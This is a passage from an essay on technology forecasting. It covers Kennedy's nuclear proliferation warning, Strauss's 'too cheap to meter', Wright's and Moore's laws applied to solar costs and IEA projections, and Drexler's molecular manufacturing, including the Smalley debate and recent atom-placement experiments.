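By 1975, at most seven countries had nuclear weapons. China had joined the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, India had carried out a test, and Israel probably had weapons that it didn't acknowledge. More than sixty years after Kennedy's warning, nine countries have them. Pakistan and North Korea have joined since 1975, while South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm,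 puts the world total at about 12,187 warheads in January 2026.

Kennedy was describing a possibility, so the low count doesn't strictly refute him. He also said "unless we are successful", meaning in the talks on a nuclear test ban. That condition is often left out, as Rutherford's was. *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012), for example, replaces it with three dots.

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in August 1963 to ban all nuclear tests except those underground. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without the bomb promised not to get one, and those with it promised to work towards disarmament. Kennedy's defenders can therefore say that his warning did not come true because people acted on it.

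### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Anyone whose alarming prediction has failed can claim that people heeded it, so the claim needs evidence.

Knowing which countries were trying to build a bomb before anyone pressured them to stop would help explain why Kennedy's warning didn't come true. In the 1970s South Korea and Taiwan both had weapons programmes and gave them up under heavy American pressure, which supports Kennedy's defenders. Canada had taken part in the wartime project and could have built a bomb within years, but never tried. If most of the countries Kennedy had in mind were like Canada, his warning failed because he assumed that countries able to build a bomb would want one.

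Defenders also need to show that the fear of proliferation led to the action, and that the action worked. Kennedy's case meets the first requirement, since he gave this fear as his reason for continuing the talks. It is less clear that a test ban did much by itself, because South Africa built its bombs without a confirmed test.

The most convincing evidence would be a forecast with two numbers, one for a world with the treaties and one for a world without them. People can then check the number for the world that happened. If forecasters who work this way are usually right about that number, there is some reason to trust them about the other. Kennedy gave only the number for a world without success. (The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues have since scored many experts' forecasts of proliferation.)

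Recent events may be a further test of whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty kept the number of nuclear powers low. The treaty's review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed final document, and SIPRI's director thinks the bargain behind the treaty is weakening. If the treaty did keep the number low, the number should start to rise. But a rise would be hard to attribute to the treaty's weakening alone, because wars and doubts about American protection are also giving countries new reasons to want nuclear weapons.

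Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. The American Nuclear Society's history *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* describes how the memorandum led to a British committee whose 1941 report significantly influenced the American programme. Frisch and Peierls, who wrote because they feared a German bomb, therefore helped to bring about an American one. Their underestimate of the uranium needed may have mattered, since a correct figure might have put the British government off. They understood that the forecast was dangerous, and asked for secrecy in case a rumour set "a German scientist thinking along the right lines". Rutherford's speech set Szilard thinking, which was presumably the opposite of what Rutherford wanted.

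### Too cheap to meter

Szilard had written to the financier Lewis Strauss in January 1939 with news of fission. By 1954 Strauss was chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, and in a speech to science writers that year he said it was not too much to expect that their children would have "electrical energy too cheap to meter". He also looked forward to much longer lives and an end to great famines. The failure of his electricity prediction can't be excused by saying that people prevented it, because his government wanted cheap nuclear power and spent heavily on it.

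Some defenders of the nuclear industry say that Strauss meant fusion, the joining of light nuclei, which was then a secret project. In *Too Cheap to Meter*, Thomas Wellock, a historian at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, makes a good case that Strauss meant fission. A few days later, reporters asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", an old name for reactors, and he replied that it might be close at hand. When he revealed the fusion programme in 1955, he called fusion power a very long-range prospect.

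The physics behind his optimism was sound, because a little uranium does hold an enormous amount of energy. The mistake was in the economics, and people in the power industry pointed it out at the time. The president of an electricity company in Cleveland called the phrase "a myth", because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. If fuel is a fifth of the bill, then

bill with free fuel = (1 − 1/5) × old bill = 80% of the old bill

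Strauss compared his cheap electricity to water, which many households got without a meter, so he may have meant a small flat charge rather than no charge. Even a small flat charge would require the reactor, the power lines and the staff to be cheap, because a company would still have to pay for them if its uranium were free.

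## Solar power and cost curves

While Strauss's nuclear electricity became more expensive, the price of solar panels fell sharply. *How predictable is technological progress?* by Farmer and Lafond (2015) puts the 1956 price of a solar panel at $256 for each watt it could produce in full sunlight, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 the price had fallen by a factor of roughly 2,330, to 82 cents per watt.

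The forecasters who best predicted how fast solar panels would get cheaper used trend extrapolation, which means continuing a measured regularity forward without a theory of why it holds. No physical theory predicted the rate. The scaling laws of AI research are also regularities of this kind. Extrapolation is a weaker basis for prediction than the physics of rockets or carbon dioxide, because nobody knows in advance when the regularity will stop.

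### Wright's law and Moore's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, published a study of what it cost to build aeroplanes. Each time the total number built doubled, the labour needed for one plane fell by about 20%. Wright's law is the general version, in which cost falls by a fixed fraction with every doubling of cumulative output, meaning everything made so far:

cost = first cost × (cumulative output)^(−*b*)

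If the cost falls 20% per doubling, then 2^(−*b*) = 0.8 and *b* is about 0.32. After ten doublings the factory has made 1,024 units, and each now costs 0.8^10, or about 11%, as much as the first. Another ten doublings would bring the cost down to about 1%, but the factory would have to make more than a million units in total.

Moore's law ties improvement to time instead. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling every year. In the general version, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, however much anyone makes:

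cost = starting cost × *e*^(−rate × years)

If Wright's law describes cause and effect, governments can make a technology cheaper by buying a lot of it, whereas if Moore's law does, they only have to wait. But the economist Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that nobody can tell the two laws apart while output grows exponentially. Suppose output doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. Then the cost falls by about 10.6% every year, which is the kind of steady decline that Moore's law predicts.

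### Forecasting from past dates

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six such formulas on 62 technologies, including transistors, chemicals and beer, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. It used hindcasting, which means fitting a formula only to data from before some past date, predicting the costs after that date and comparing them with the real ones.

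Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Sahal's argument implies that the two should perform similarly here, since cumulative output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. A formula that combined the two laws fitted the past well but predicted so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Lafond and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one law missed, the other usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

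Farmer and Lafond wanted to know how large forecast errors should be. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They then made 6,391 forecasts over horizons of up to 20 years, basing each on only the five most recent yearly changes in cost.

### Why errors grow with the horizon

Their basic model is a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a steady amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so if a silicon shortage raises the price of panels this year, next year's fall starts from the higher price, and the price has no tendency to return to the old trend line.

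A forecaster who looks *t* years ahead using *m* years of past changes will be wrong for two reasons. The first is the future shocks. Each one is independent of the others, so some of them cancel out, and their combined squared error grows in proportion to *t*. The second is that the forecaster has to estimate the drift from the past, which also contained shocks. Averaging over *m* years reduces the squared error in the yearly drift to 1/*m* of the squared size of one shock. But the forecaster then applies the same wrong drift every year, so after *t* years the error is *t* times as large and its square is *t*² times as large. Adding the two parts gives

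squared error ≈ *t* + *t*²/*m*

in units of one year's squared shock. (A further correction, for having to estimate the size of the shocks, is important only when *m* is small.)

With a horizon of 20 years, 5 years of data give 20 + 400/5, or 100, and 33 years give 20 + 400/33, or about 32. The typical error is the square root of this result, so the longer record reduces it from 10 times a typical yearly shock to less than 6. Once the horizon is longer than the record, misestimating the drift becomes the larger source of error.

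The real squared errors were about twice as large as this. The shocks were not quite independent, since bad years tended to follow bad years. Farmer and Lafond added one number to the model to allow for this, and the predicted errors then matched the real ones well at nearly every horizon up to 20 years. They chose the number to fit the errors, so the match is weaker evidence for the model than it looks, though a single number could easily have failed to fit so many horizons. Beyond 11 years there were signs that progress was a little slower than forecast.

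This success is compatible with Popper's argument, because the method predicts the combined effect of many small improvements without predicting what engineers will discover. Wells similarly hoped to predict the shape of a sand heap without following the grains. The growth of knowledge, which Popper thought would defeat prediction, has had a fairly regular effect on cost in these industries.

### The official projections

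The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, has repeatedly underestimated the growth of solar power by a wide margin. In 2000 it expected the world to have 18 gigawatts (GW, or billion watts) of solar panels by 2020, according to Energy Bulletin, but the world had more than 700 GW by then. Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions* (2024) describes a projection from early 2016 of about 50 GW of new panels a year. The world installed about 450 GW in 2023. In the agency's main scenario from 2018, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018), yearly installations declined until 2035, to about 90 GW. They reached 664 GW in 2025.

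In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections in the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook*, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey describes how the agency raised its starting point every year to match the latest installations, but kept projecting that annual installations would stay at about that level. The agency did much better on total energy demand. pv magazine reports on a study of all its outlooks from 1993 to 2022, which found those projections largely accurate.

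The International Energy Agency says its projections show what would happen under stated policies and are not forecasts, as the researcher Auke Hoekstra recounts in pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020). Governments later adopted stronger policies. This is a reasonable defence of a conditional forecast, and it may excuse some of the error in projected installations.

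It is much less convincing for costs. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, found that the IEA and other modellers projected costs that were far too high, even in scenarios with the strongest climate policies and the fastest innovation. They collected 2,905 projections, by nine modelling teams, of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projected rate would have left 77% of the original cost, whereas the actual rate left 20%.

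Many of these teams used Wright's law, but they added minimum costs and limits on how fast anyone could install panels, partly to stop their models from switching the whole world to solar almost at once. Real costs then fell below one minimum after another. Clarke would probably have called the modellers' decision to overrule a good formula a failure of nerve.

### Experts against formulas

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng et al., 2021) compares experts' past cost forecasts for six energy technologies with forecasts made from Wright's and Moore's laws using only the data available at the time. The laws' forecast ranges contained the actual 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the laws' central estimates were closer for five of the six technologies.

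The experts tended to give narrower ranges, and Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that experts on technology are often seriously overconfident. Nearly all the forecasts, whether from experts or formulas, underestimated how far costs would fall.

### What a fast transition would cost

Way and colleagues used Wright's law to estimate the cost of replacing fossil fuels. They compared a fast transition, finished by about 2050, with a slow one, finished by about 2070, and with a world that keeps burning fossil fuels. For solar, wind, batteries and the machines that make hydrogen, they set the output in each scenario and calculated a range of costs from it. They assumed no downward trend in the prices of coal, oil and gas, because after inflation those fuels cost about what they did 140 years ago.

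The fast transition had about an 80% chance of costing less than no transition, even without counting damage from climate change. Its expected saving was about $12 trillion with future costs discounted at 1.4% a year, and about $5 trillion at 5%. The slow transition saved less because the world would keep paying for fuel for decades longer.

These forecasts depend on a demanding condition. The energy supplied by solar power had grown by 44% a year for 30 years, and the fast scenario needs growth to stay only somewhat below the long-term trend for another decade or so.

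### Checking against 2025 and 2026

Farmer and Lafond expected the price of solar modules to keep falling by about 10% a year. Applied to the 2013 price of 82 cents a watt, that rate gives a central forecast of 25 cents for 2025, in 2013 dollars. Their formula puts the 95% range at roughly 5 cents to $1.27. By 2025 Chinese factories were selling modules for about 10 cents a watt, or about 7 cents in 2013 dollars. That is inside the range, but the range is easy to hit because its top is 25 times its bottom. The real price was far below the central forecast, but many manufacturers were selling at a loss, so their costs had probably fallen less than their prices.

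Farmer and Lafond also extrapolated output, with more warnings. Solar energy had grown by 42.5% a year and total energy use by 2.6%, so from a share of 0.22% in 2013 they calculated that solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. On the same assumptions, the share in 2025 should have been

0.22% × (1.425/1.026)^12 ≈ 11%

According to RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established*, solar panels met about 9% of the world's electricity demand in 2025. Electricity takes up about 40% of the world's energy, so solar's share of the total was about 4%. The extrapolation was almost three times too high, but it was more useful than the IEA's optimistic scenario of the time, in which solar reached 16% of electricity only in 2050.

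Growth has since slowed sharply. Yearly installations rose by 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. The research firm BloombergNEF expects them to fall by 10.8% in 2026, to 584 GW, according to pv magazine's *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026). Early in 2025, the firm had forecast 753 GW for 2026, 29% more than it now expects. It therefore appears to have overestimated installations, after decades in which other forecasters had underestimated them.

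Most of the fall comes from China, which installed 57% of the world's new panels in 2025. DonanımHaber's *BloombergNEF, 2026'da güneş enerjisi kurulumlarının düşmesini bekliyor* (2026) reports that China installed 71.8 GW in the first half of 2026, down from 212.2 GW a year earlier. pv magazine's *Global solar installations face first annual decline in eight years* (2026) reports that the analytics firm GlobalData attributes the fall mainly to a change in how China sets the price paid for solar power. A cost curve could not have predicted that policy change.

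The IEA's forecast of flat annual solar additions may finally be about right. Its 2025 outlook projects that the world will add an average of 540 to 650 GW a year until 2035, depending on the scenario (TaiyangNews, *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*). A single year isn't enough to tell whether this reflects better modelling or the IEA's old habit of forecasting flat additions.

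The slowdown should also make the predictions of Wright's law and Moore's law diverge. The world passed 3,000 GW of solar panels in early 2026, and the industry body SolarPower Europe expects 6,600 GW by 2030, slightly more than one doubling in about five years. At 20% per doubling, Wright's law predicts that costs will fall by about 22% over that period. Moore's law, at 10% a year, predicts a fall of 41%. But Farmer and Lafond's formula implies that a five-year forecast for solar is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.6, which is more than the difference between the two predictions. Researchers would need to see the same slowdown in many technologies to tell which law predicts better.

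### When trends end

Trends in technology do end or change pace. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* notes that the doubling time for components on a chip lengthened from one year to two. Over a decade, the first rate gives a 1,000-fold increase and the second a 32-fold one. Farmer and Lafond reply that their data already contain such breaks. Their method still worked, and the errors they measured include the effect of the breaks.

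The reply holds for horizons of up to 20 years, the range of the main test. Tests at horizons of up to 73 years gave much the same results, but only one of the records used, for American milk, covers more than 40 years. For the more distant future, we can sometimes forecast a limit from the parts of a technology that don't improve. Fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of electricity from coal, and the price of coal has no downward trend. So even if power stations became free, electricity from coal would still cost about 40% of what it does now, unless the stations also burned less fuel. The Cleveland electricity executive could have shown Strauss the same calculation. Sunlight is free, but panels need glass, aluminium and land, and people have to install them. These costs will eventually set a floor on the cost of solar power, but modellers' estimates of that floor have so far been far too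 high.

A panel can also get cheaper while its electricity becomes less valuable. All the panels in a region produce most at midday, so each new one adds power when there is already plenty. SolarPower Europe blames overloaded grids and negative electricity prices for holding back installations in a growing number of countries. Batteries help, and they have been getting cheaper at about the same rate as panels.

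### Which way the cause runs

Costs may fall because factories learn from making more panels, but people also buy more panels because the cost has fallen. Either would produce the pattern Wright found. Way and colleagues accept that experience does not lower costs directly and treat it as an easily measured stand-in for research and effort.

François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer studied American military production during the Second World War, when the government ordered huge numbers of weapons for reasons that had little to do with price. They attributed the fall in costs about equally to growing experience and to the passage of time. If the same holds for solar, neither law fully explains the fall in costs, and buying more panels makes them cheaper, but by less than Wright's law alone would suggest.

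A government that wants to change output needs to know whether higher output makes costs fall, but a forecaster who only extends the trend can ignore this as long as output keeps growing as before. Way and colleagues repeated their calculations with Moore's law, in which extra purchases have no effect on the price, and reached similar conclusions. Their case for a fast transition therefore depends less on whether output drives the fall in costs than on whether costs keep falling.

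### Nuclear power and the choice of technologies

The most serious objection is that researchers choose which technologies to study after those technologies have succeeded. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies, including nuclear electricity, because the costs showed no clear fall. They made this choice using the full records, including the years that the hindcasts were supposed to predict, which a forecaster at the time would not have had.

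Nuclear and solar power came into use at almost the same time. The first commercial nuclear power station opened in 1956, and solar cells were first put to practical use in 1958, on the Vanguard I satellite. Reactor builders gained decades of experience, yet the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States rose by a factor of two or three. For several decades, US experts continued to underestimate that cost by a factor of about three. A forecast made in 1960 using Wright's law, with costs falling 20% for each doubling of cumulative production, would have been right about solar and badly wrong about nuclear.

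Nuclear power is one of many technologies that have not become cheaper. Way and colleagues estimate that the vast majority of technologies have had roughly constant costs after inflation. So the hindcasts give good evidence about future costs for a technology whose costs have already been falling, but very little about whether a new technology's costs will start to fall. The solar forecast was reasonable in 2010 because more than 30 years of prices were available, but it would have been a guess in 1958.

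One likely explanation for the difference is how people make the two products. A factory makes millions of nearly identical panels, and its engineers can test a change within weeks. Builders put up reactors one at a time, on site, often to a different design, and regulators kept adding safety requirements. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues (2024) that uses such differences to estimate a technology's rate of improvement. Experts rate how complex the technology's design is and how much each customer needs it altered. When the researchers checked the method on onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the predicted cost ranges overlapped the real ones by 83 to 100%. All three had become cheaper, so the check doesn't show whether the method would have identified nuclear power as the one to avoid.

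## Molecular manufacturing, worked out on paper and still unbuilt

A forecaster can extend a cost curve only for something that people already make. Nobody has made a product by molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would build large objects by joining molecules in chosen places. The American engineer Eric Drexler tried to use established physics and chemistry to work out what such machines could do, mainly in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. More than thirty years later, his main claims have been neither confirmed nor refuted.

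The charitable foundation Open Philanthropy lists the capabilities Drexler claimed. Each device would carry out more than a million operations a second. A system of devices would assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours, and a production system could double itself in the same time.

A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms. If each operation adds one atom, a device performing a million operations a second adds 10^10 atoms in 10,000 seconds, so assembling the kilogram in that time would take about 5 × 10^15 devices. No ordinary factory could supply that many. But if each device could copy itself every 10,000 seconds, a single device could multiply to that number in 53 doublings, or about six days.

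### Designing what nobody can build yet

Drexler's method was exploratory engineering. LessWrong's *Exploratory Engineering* points out that this method, unlike ordinary engineering, produces an understanding of what people could make rather than a product.

Drexler couldn't test his designs, so he adopted strict rules for rejecting them. Phoenix quotes some of these rules in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*. Drexler rejected any device that would break the second law of thermodynamics or need a material stronger than accepted physical models describe. He left wide safety margins and aimed only at lower bounds, meaning levels of performance that some physically possible device could match or exceed. His method doesn't predict when such a device might be built.

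Anyone making a best guess about the speed of the fastest computer of 2100 has to allow for every design that might be invented by then, so Popper's argument applies in full. The argument doesn't apply to a lower bound on that speed, because a lower bound requires only one design that would work.

Safety margins make the lower bound more reliable. If a designer overestimates a part's strength by a factor of two, but the machine uses only a tenth of the estimated strength, the part is still strong enough. The margin will make the machine bulkier or slower than it might have been, so its performance would be a poor best guess but is still a valid lower bound.

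Margins matter most in machines with many parts. If a machine has 20 subsystems and each has an independent 95% chance of working, the chance that they all work is 0.95^20, or 36%. If wide margins raise each chance to 99.9%, the chance that they all work rises to 98%. But margins protect only against the kinds of error the designer has thought of. Wells left nuclear fusion out of his forecast of a frozen Earth, and a generous margin on every number would not have corrected that omission.

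### How much a molecular part shakes

Heat keeps every object moving slightly, and a machine can't put a molecule in the right place if its arm shakes too much. A part that something holds in position behaves like a weight on a spring. Pushing it a distance *x* out of place stores an energy of ½ × stiffness × *x*², and random heat supplies ½*kT* on average, where *T* is the temperature in kelvin and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Setting the two energies equal gives the typical size of the shaking:

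jitter = √(*kT* / stiffness)

At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, *kT* is 4.1 × 10^-21 joules. For a part with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre,

jitter = √(4.1 × 10^-21 / 10) ≈ 2 × 10^-11 metres, or 0.02 nanometres

The bond between two carbon atoms in diamond is about 0.15 nanometres long, more than seven times as much.

Jitter is the typical displacement, and larger ones happen occasionally. If a reaction fails whenever the part is more than 0.1 nanometres off in one direction, it will fail about once in a million attempts. Doubling the stiffness lowers the rate to about four in a trillion, so even a moderate margin of extra stiffness makes failures much rarer.

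Too little stiffness does as much damage. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle stress in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) that the whole mechanical loop from the tool's tip to the workpiece has to be stiff. If the arm and the tip each have a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, the combination has only 5, and the error rate rises to about one in 2,000.

The calculation gives good reason to think that heat alone wouldn't prevent a sufficiently stiff machine from choosing between neighbouring atoms at room temperature. It doesn't show that the molecules will form the intended bond once they meet, or that the atoms around them will stay in place. It also doesn't show how to build the arm, which has about four million atoms in Drexler's design. In *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (2024), Rintamaki, an enthusiast, judges that the mathematics works well enough to be interesting, though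 perhaps not at the speeds and strengths Drexler suggested, and finds only a handful of relevant experiments.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, disputed Drexler's lower bound on what future technology could do. In *Scientific American* in September 2001, he forecast a limit, writing that self-replicating mechanical nanobots "are simply not possible in our world".

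Smalley gave two reasons. The atoms near a chemical reaction all affect one another, so he thought a machine would have to control many of them at once. Its fingers would also be made of atoms, and there wouldn't be room for enough fingers in a space about a nanometre across. He called this the problem of fat fingers. He also described a problem of sticky fingers, in which the machine bonds to the atom it is moving and can't release it in the right place.

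Drexler and several colleagues, including Freitas and Merkle, replied that many reactions involve only two reactants, so a machine could fix one to a surface and hold the other with a single tool. They accepted that some atoms would stick to some tools, but said a designer could choose combinations that wouldn't. They also cited the ribosome, the structure in living cells that assembles proteins from amino acids in a programmed order. They argued that because it has neither problem, neither can be fundamental.

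Smalley claimed that molecular assembly was impossible because of the fingers it would need. Drexler needed only one working tool to refute this, and the ribosome is one, although making proteins in water is very different from making diamond in a vacuum. Chemists have since found ways around the shortage of space for the fingers. *Constructing covalent organic nanoarchitectures molecule by molecule via scanning probe manipulation* (2021) describes how a flat surface can hold the reacting molecules in line so that fingers don't have to.

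Smalley and Drexler also disagreed about speed. Smalley had based his calculation on a device that places a billion atoms a second. Drexler and his colleagues answered that *Nanosystems* assumed a million a second, and that machines running at Smalley's speed would overheat and fall apart within milliseconds.

Smalley made a better objection in December 2003, when *Chemical & Engineering News* printed an exchange between him and Drexler. He agreed that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But he said that all the enzymes he knew of worked in water, and that nothing that works in water can make a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. He asked what other chemistry Drexler had in mind. Drexler said that his machines would need neither enzymes nor a liquid, because they would hold the right molecules together mechanically and keep the wrong ones apart. Smalley thought that pushing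 molecules together would usually give the wrong product.

The jitter calculation doesn't help here, because the question is which bonds form after the molecules have met. But Smalley was talking about most reactions, and a factory might need only a few dozen reliable ones. Experiments could settle the matter, but there were hardly any in 2003. One that year was by a Japanese group, which picked up single silicon atoms and put them back at 78 kelvin, using only mechanical contact.

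Smalley had been less sure about limits a year before his article. Freitas and Merkle quote him as saying in October 2000 that when scientists call something impossible, "they're probably wrong". Clarke's First Law is the same claim, limited to elderly scientists.

### What the National Academies found

The US National Academies considered Drexler's work in 2006, in a review of federal nanotechnology research requested by Congress. According to Open Philanthropy, the reviewers identified no specific flaw in his calculations, but they declined to rely on them because they thought nobody could yet predict the speeds, error rates and efficiencies that molecular manufacturing systems would eventually reach. They recommended funding experiments.

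Drexler had claimed only a lower bound on performance. The reviewers were partly rejecting a forecast he hadn't made, of the range of performance people will eventually attain, which can only be a best guess. But they also reasonably doubted the bound. It depends on millions of parts working together, so it is only as reliable as the designer's list of what could go wrong, and engineers usually complete that list by building something and watching it fail.

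Phoenix, who worked for a group that promoted responsible use of the technology, argues that a scientist who can't find a specific error should say "I don't know". That is a fair reply to anyone who calls molecular manufacturing impossible, but it doesn't give others much reason to believe in the technology, since few specialists had checked Drexler's book closely. Even experts who found some version plausible had reservations. The physicist Philip Moriarty told Open Philanthropy that he expected it to work with only a limited range of materials.

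### From possible to reachable

A design that would work if it existed may still be impossible to build starting from the tools people have. The website Fourmilab describes growing agreement in the 1990s that molecular factories, once they existed, could build more molecular factories, but nobody could see clearly how to build the first one.

In *Nanosystems*, Drexler plans his proposed route backwards. He starts from machinery made of diamond-like material, asks what simpler machines could build it, and continues down to molecules that chemists could make in a liquid. Each stage must be able to build the next, so the route fails if any stage is missing. Showing from physics that the last machine would run does not show that every stage before it is possible. Richard Jones, another physicist whom Open Philanthropy interviewed, doubted the step from soft, protein-like machines to hard ones.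 The rocket engineers who followed Tsiolkovsky had an easier path, because a small rocket works on the same principle as a large one and Goddard could build his in a workshop.

### From reachable to worth building

People also have to want the result enough to pay for it. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a mature system could in principle make products for $1 to $1,000 a kilogram, using raw materials such as propane that cost 10 to 50 cents a kilogram. Their estimate leaves out development, distribution and regulatory costs.

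Strauss made a similar calculation when he reasoned from cheap uranium to cheap electricity and left out the cost of the power station. Drexler and his followers have more reason to leave out the cost of the factory, because a factory that copies itself would also be cheap. But that saving comes only once such a factory exists. Someone has to pay for every earlier stage of development, either because it produces something useful or because a sponsor is willing to wait for decades.

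### From built to dated

A forecaster who is sure that someone will build a machine still doesn't know when. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, Hanson accepts Drexler's physics and calls him a hero, but complains that the physics gives little indication of how fast the technology will develop. Drexler's conclusions would hold whether technology kept improving at its present rate for a few more centuries or progress became ten times slower and took millennia.

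Hanson himself guessed that in the 27 years after Drexler's first book, *Engines of Creation* (1986), people had covered 10 to 30% of the distance. At a steady pace the whole journey would take

27 / 0.3 = 90 years to 27 / 0.1 = 270 years

Subtracting the 27 years leaves about 60 to 240 years, which Hanson rounded to one to three centuries. The division is sound, but the percentages are his impression, and he asked for better estimates.

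Hanson objected more strongly to Drexler's expectation that the technology might arrive suddenly. Drexler expected this mainly because a finished system could do many things quickly. Hanson answered that jet planes circle the world quickly, but that hardly meant the first country with any industry could conquer it. He also thought Drexler was wrong to expect people to stop competing once they had plenty, since most economists have given up the idea that people will ever feel they have enough. Drexler's safety margins apply only to the machines, so they don't support his predictions about society.

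In the mid-2010s, Drexler and Phoenix told Open Philanthropy that a powerful form of molecular manufacturing might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The other experts all expected it later. Neither condition was met, so the technology's absence doesn't refute their estimate. According to a commenter on *how and why to read drexler on ai*, Drexler also predicted in 1986 that a worldwide hypertext system would be available within ten years. The World Wide Web was public by 1991. Hypertext needed only software and a network that was already growing, not new manufacturing technology.

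### Bostrom's completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom proposed a premise that would let a forecaster infer that a possible technology will be built. His technological completion conjecture holds that, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Drexler states a looser version in Edge's *Drexler's Law*, that physical technology "evolves toward limits set by physical law".

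If the conjecture is true, people can develop every important capability that the laws of physics allow, and someone will find each one worth the effort. Bostrom acknowledged that it could be false. Some capability might remain too difficult however long people worked on it, or people might be able to develop it and never do so. The conjecture is supposed to rule out both possibilities, so it can't also be evidence against them.

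There is some reason to expect that molecular manufacturing will eventually be built. Over a very long time, many groups will have the chance to try, and only one needs to succeed. There are also precedents. Rintamaki notes that people worked out the theory of rockets and computers decades before anyone built a practical version.

But people remember those examples because they succeeded. A fair test would start with a list of capabilities that engineers had once worked out on paper and count how many were built. Even then, nobody could count the rest as failures, because the conjecture has no deadline. A base on the Moon has been in official plans since 1969, and a believer can say that it is merely late. The conjecture is also limited to "important" capabilities, so a believer can dismiss whatever people never built as unimportant.

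Computers also show that the conjecture is weaker than Drexler needs it to be. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer made of metal gears in the 1830s but never completed it. Programmable computing arrived about a century later through electronics. The conjecture held, but a forecast that people would compute with Babbage's gears would have been wrong. Similarly, people may one day get very strong materials and extremely efficient computers by some other route, and the conjecture would then hold even if they never built the machines in *Nanosystems*.

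The conjecture is a sensible starting assumption for a forecast about the next ten thousand years, but it is nearly useless for one about the next fifty, because it fits success in 2050 and in 5050 equally well.

### Designed proteins

Before he wrote either book, Drexler (1981) argued in *Molecular engineering* that once scientists could design protein molecules, they would have a path to building devices to complex atomic specifications. The proteins would serve as parts of molecular machinery, which would position reactive groups of atoms precisely enough to make better devices.

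Scientists can now design proteins. In 2003 David Baker's laboratory in Seattle made one with a shape unknown in nature, and in 2024 Baker shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. Biochemists have since designed proteins that bind to chosen targets, assemble themselves into cages or speed up simple reactions. Drexler's argument started from the assumption that people would learn to design proteins, and he was right about that, though no one could yet design one from scratch when he made it.

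No one has yet built the general-purpose building machinery. Money is probably part of the reason. A protein that blocks a virus can become a medicine within years, but a protein that forms part of an assembler has no buyer until the other parts exist.

### Placing carbon atoms in 2026

The clearest recent progress has come by another route, from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. Its researchers use a scanning tunnelling microscope, which detects single atoms by measuring a tiny electric current between a surface and a probe. Normally a sharp probe scans a flat sample. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) introduced the reverse arrangement, in which tall molecules stand on the sample beneath a flat silicon chip. Each molecule works as both a probe and a tool.

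In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used such molecules to place carbon. Each tool stands on three legs and carries a pair of carbon atoms under a protective iodine atom. The researchers first remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip to create a reactive spot. They knock off the iodine with a voltage, line up the tool with the spot and switch the voltage off. Then they bring the surfaces together in steps of 0.05 nanometres. The carbon bonds to the chip and breaks away from the tool when the researchers pull the surfaces apart.

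This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The largest pattern had 18 carbon atoms. The team also added second pairs on top of the first to make four-carbon chains, which suggests that the method can build outwards from the surface. The results are a good answer to the claim that "fat" and "sticky" fingers rule out such chemistry altogether, because a single tool was enough and it usually released the carbon.

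Stickiness is still a problem. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same kind of tool, used on bare silicon, left its carbon behind only 54% of the time and often tore out a silicon atom instead. The bond that had to break and the bond that had to hold differed in strength by less than 1%. The team then made a tool for removing silicon by replacing a germanium atom in the old design with carbon and shortening the legs. The new tool succeeded in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin. Drexler was right that a designer can choose tools that work more reliably, though Smalley was also right that a machine doesn't automatically produce the intended reaction.

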